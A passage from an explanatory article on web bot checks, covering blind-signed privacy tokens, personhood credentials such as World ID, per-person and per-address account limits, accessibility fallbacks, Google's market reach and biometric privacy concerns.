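For example, let n be 33, e be 3 and d be 7. The phone picks token 5 and hides it with r = 2, which gives 5 × 2³ = 40, or a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The issuer signs the 7 and returns 28. The phone divides 28 by 2 to get the signature, 14. The site cubes 14, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the token. The issuer saw only 7 and 28, and the site saw only 5 and 14. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, which makes it impractical to work out d or guess r.

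If the issuer allows each phone 20 tokens a day, someone with 50 phones can make at most 1,000 requests a day that require a token, no matter how many network addresses they use. The site can tell that each request used part of some phone's allowance, but not which phone's. In practice, though, the issuer and the site may be able to guess who used a token if they compare the times in their records, or if very few people use that issuer.

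### Credentials for people instead of phones

In the 2024 paper *Personhood Credentials*, Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues proposed a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. The two main requirements are that an issuer gives each person no more than one credential, even someone with 50 phones, and that nobody, including the issuer, can link what the holder does on different sites. The issuer could be a government or a private body that checks people in some other way.

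The requirements seem to conflict, because a site needs to notice when the same person returns. One solution is to give the holder a different pseudonym on every site:

pseudonym = hash(holder's secret, site's name)

As with hashed passwords, nobody can easily work out the secret from the pseudonym. The same secret and site always produce the same pseudonym, so a shop can see that someone already has two accounts. Another shop gets an unrelated pseudonym for the same person, so the two shops can't match their customer lists by comparing pseudonyms. The holder also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the secret belongs to somebody on the issuer's list without showing who.

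World ID is the best-known working example. It was developed by Tools for Humanity, which was co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. People enrol at a device called an Orb, which photographs their eyes and converts the pattern of each iris into a code. If the code matches that of someone already enrolled, the person can't get a second credential. Otherwise, they receive a credential that is stored on their phone and uses zero-knowledge proofs much as described above.

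These credentials suit browser agents better than a hand test does. A customer could let a shopping agent use the credential, and the shop would know that one real person was behind the visit even though software did the clicking. Google's phone check can also work with an agent, but the agent has to wait while its owner scans the code.

### A limit per address and a limit per person

The two limits lead to different sums:

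accounts under an address limit = addresses × daily cap × days

accounts under a person limit = people × cap

A limit on new accounts per address resets each day, while a limit per person can be permanent. In a hypothetical example, a site allows two new accounts per address per day, or two per person in total. An attacker with 1,000 addresses could create 2,000 accounts every day, while an attacker with 1,000 people's credentials could create 2,000 in total.

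| Time | Accounts from 1,000 addresses | Accounts from 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 30 days | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| 1 year | 730,000 | 2,000 |

On the first day, the address limit and the person limit are equally strict. After that, waiting doesn't help an attacker under the person limit, who has to find another person for every two accounts. A site could make its address limit permanent too, but it would soon refuse honest people, because addresses are reassigned and many people share them. If 500 students share one address, the address limit lets only one or two of them sign up on a given day, while the person limit turns none of them away.

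A per-person limit would also help against credential stuffing if the site asked for proof of personhood at login. With a limit of five different accounts per person per day, testing a million stolen passwords would use up 200,000 people's daily allowances. Someone who logs in for an elderly parent would stay well below the limit. The same method would limit scraping by capping how many pages each person could load, but few sites would want to demand proof of personhood from every reader.

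Each additional independent issuer a site accepts can loosen the limit. A site that accepts five, for example, may give one person five allowances. A ban also follows the person indefinitely, which is useful against fraudsters but harsh on customers the site banned by mistake.

### People without an approved device

Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) warned in May that phones without Play Services would fail the QR check by default. Most owners of such phones removed Google's software to protect their privacy. GrapheneOS says the check currently works on its system if the owner installs Google Play as an ordinary app without special privileges, but it expects Google to tighten the rules later. People without a smartphone would also fail the check.

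Google replies that anyone who can't complete the phone check can press a button to get a visual or audio puzzle instead. The hand-gesture check has the same fallback for people who can't make the gestures.

The fallback puzzle is the right choice for access, but an agent can press the button for it too. As long as a site offers the puzzle to everyone, the new check is no harder to pass than the puzzle, and Google says that automation and click farms can sometimes get past visual and audio puzzles. If Google removed the fallback, the phone check would be stronger, but some honest people would lose access. Google could instead treat a request for the puzzle as suspicious, but blind visitors would be among those who request it most often.

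Tokens exclude anyone who cannot pass the check required to get them. If only approved phones qualify, tokens improve privacy but still exclude people without such a phone. Adler and colleagues argue that several issuers should offer different ways to qualify, so that nobody depends on owning a particular device or document. World ID does not yet achieve this, because full iris enrolment requires getting to an Orb.

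### Dependence on a few companies

Zhen says Google's system protects more than 14 million domains. Ousat and colleagues scanned popular sites for four common defences and found reCAPTCHA on 92% of the sites that had one. This reach lets Google affect which phones people buy by changing what its check accepts. GrapheneOS, which has a stake because it makes a competing system, calls the scheme "enormously anti-competitive", partly because manufacturers must bundle Chrome and meet Google's other conditions to get certified.

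EFF compares the QR check to Web Environment Integrity, a 2023 Google proposal that would have had browsers send sites a signed description of the computer. EFF feared that sites would refuse visitors who blocked ads or used add-ons that make pages readable for people with poor sight. Google dropped the plan after public protests. The QR check examines the phone, so it shouldn't reveal which add-ons someone uses in a laptop's browser. But EFF's objection about locking out rival versions of Android applies fully.

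The proposal's developers defended it as giving websites information that apps could already get. Google defends Fraud Defense by saying that most visitors will see no challenge. Neither argument is a reason for Google to decide which operating systems count as trustworthy. GrapheneOS notes that phones running its system can produce hardware attestations, and that Android's basic attestation system lets a service choose which operating systems to accept. It also says Play Integrity accepts phones that have gone ten years without a security update, although Google's strictest verdict does require a recent update on newer versions of Android.

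Privacy Pass and personhood credentials can work with many issuers, which is their designers' main answer to this objection. But a standard that allows many issuers doesn't guarantee that many will exist. Small sites may accept only the one or two issuers that most of their visitors already use, just as most sites now choose reCAPTCHA.

### Biometric data

Google says it deletes the hand videos after the check, never links them to anyone's identity, records no sound and passes nothing to third parties. Google Cloud says it doesn't use reCAPTCHA data for personalised advertising. Android Authority's *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA* (2026) calls this position "a little unclear", because Google also says it stores the information it collects under its general privacy policy. Google's deletion promise explicitly covers images and videos, but not the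 21 hand coordinates.

World ID raises a more serious concern because it has to keep data derived from the iris to recognise people who try to enrol twice, and people can't replace their irises as they would a leaked password. World says the Orb deletes its photographs after sending an encrypted copy to the person's phone, and that the system splits the iris codes among several organisations so that none holds a complete one. Some regulators were not satisfied. Spain's data-protection authority ordered the project to stop collecting data there in March 2024, citing complaints that included allegations that minors had been enrolled.

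A government with a population register could issue each person one personhood credential without using biometrics, but people would then have to trust the government with a system that controls access to much of the web.

### Rented and shared credentials

Ousat and colleagues found that attackers could reuse a trusted session's reputation for automated logins. People can also hand over phones, tokens and credentials, and designers limit this in different ways. A phone's key can't be copied out of its hardware, so a fraudster needs the phone itself or someone who will use it on request. Tokens can be set to expire quickly and work on only one site, so stockpiling them is useless. World offers a face check that compares the person using a credential with the photograph taken at enrolment. This stops a buyer from using the credential alone, but the owner can still pass the check each time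 for a paying customer.

A limit on accounts per person still makes abuse more expensive when people rent out their credentials. With two accounts per person, a credential that rents for $5 adds $2.50 to the cost of each account, 25 times the average price of a phone check with a British number. If the credential rented for 20 cents, it would add the same amount as the phone check. The rent will depend largely on how poor the poorest credential holders are and how much they expect to lose. If a site later bans a rented credential's pseudonym for fraud, the holder can't buy another credential, as they could with a SIM card.
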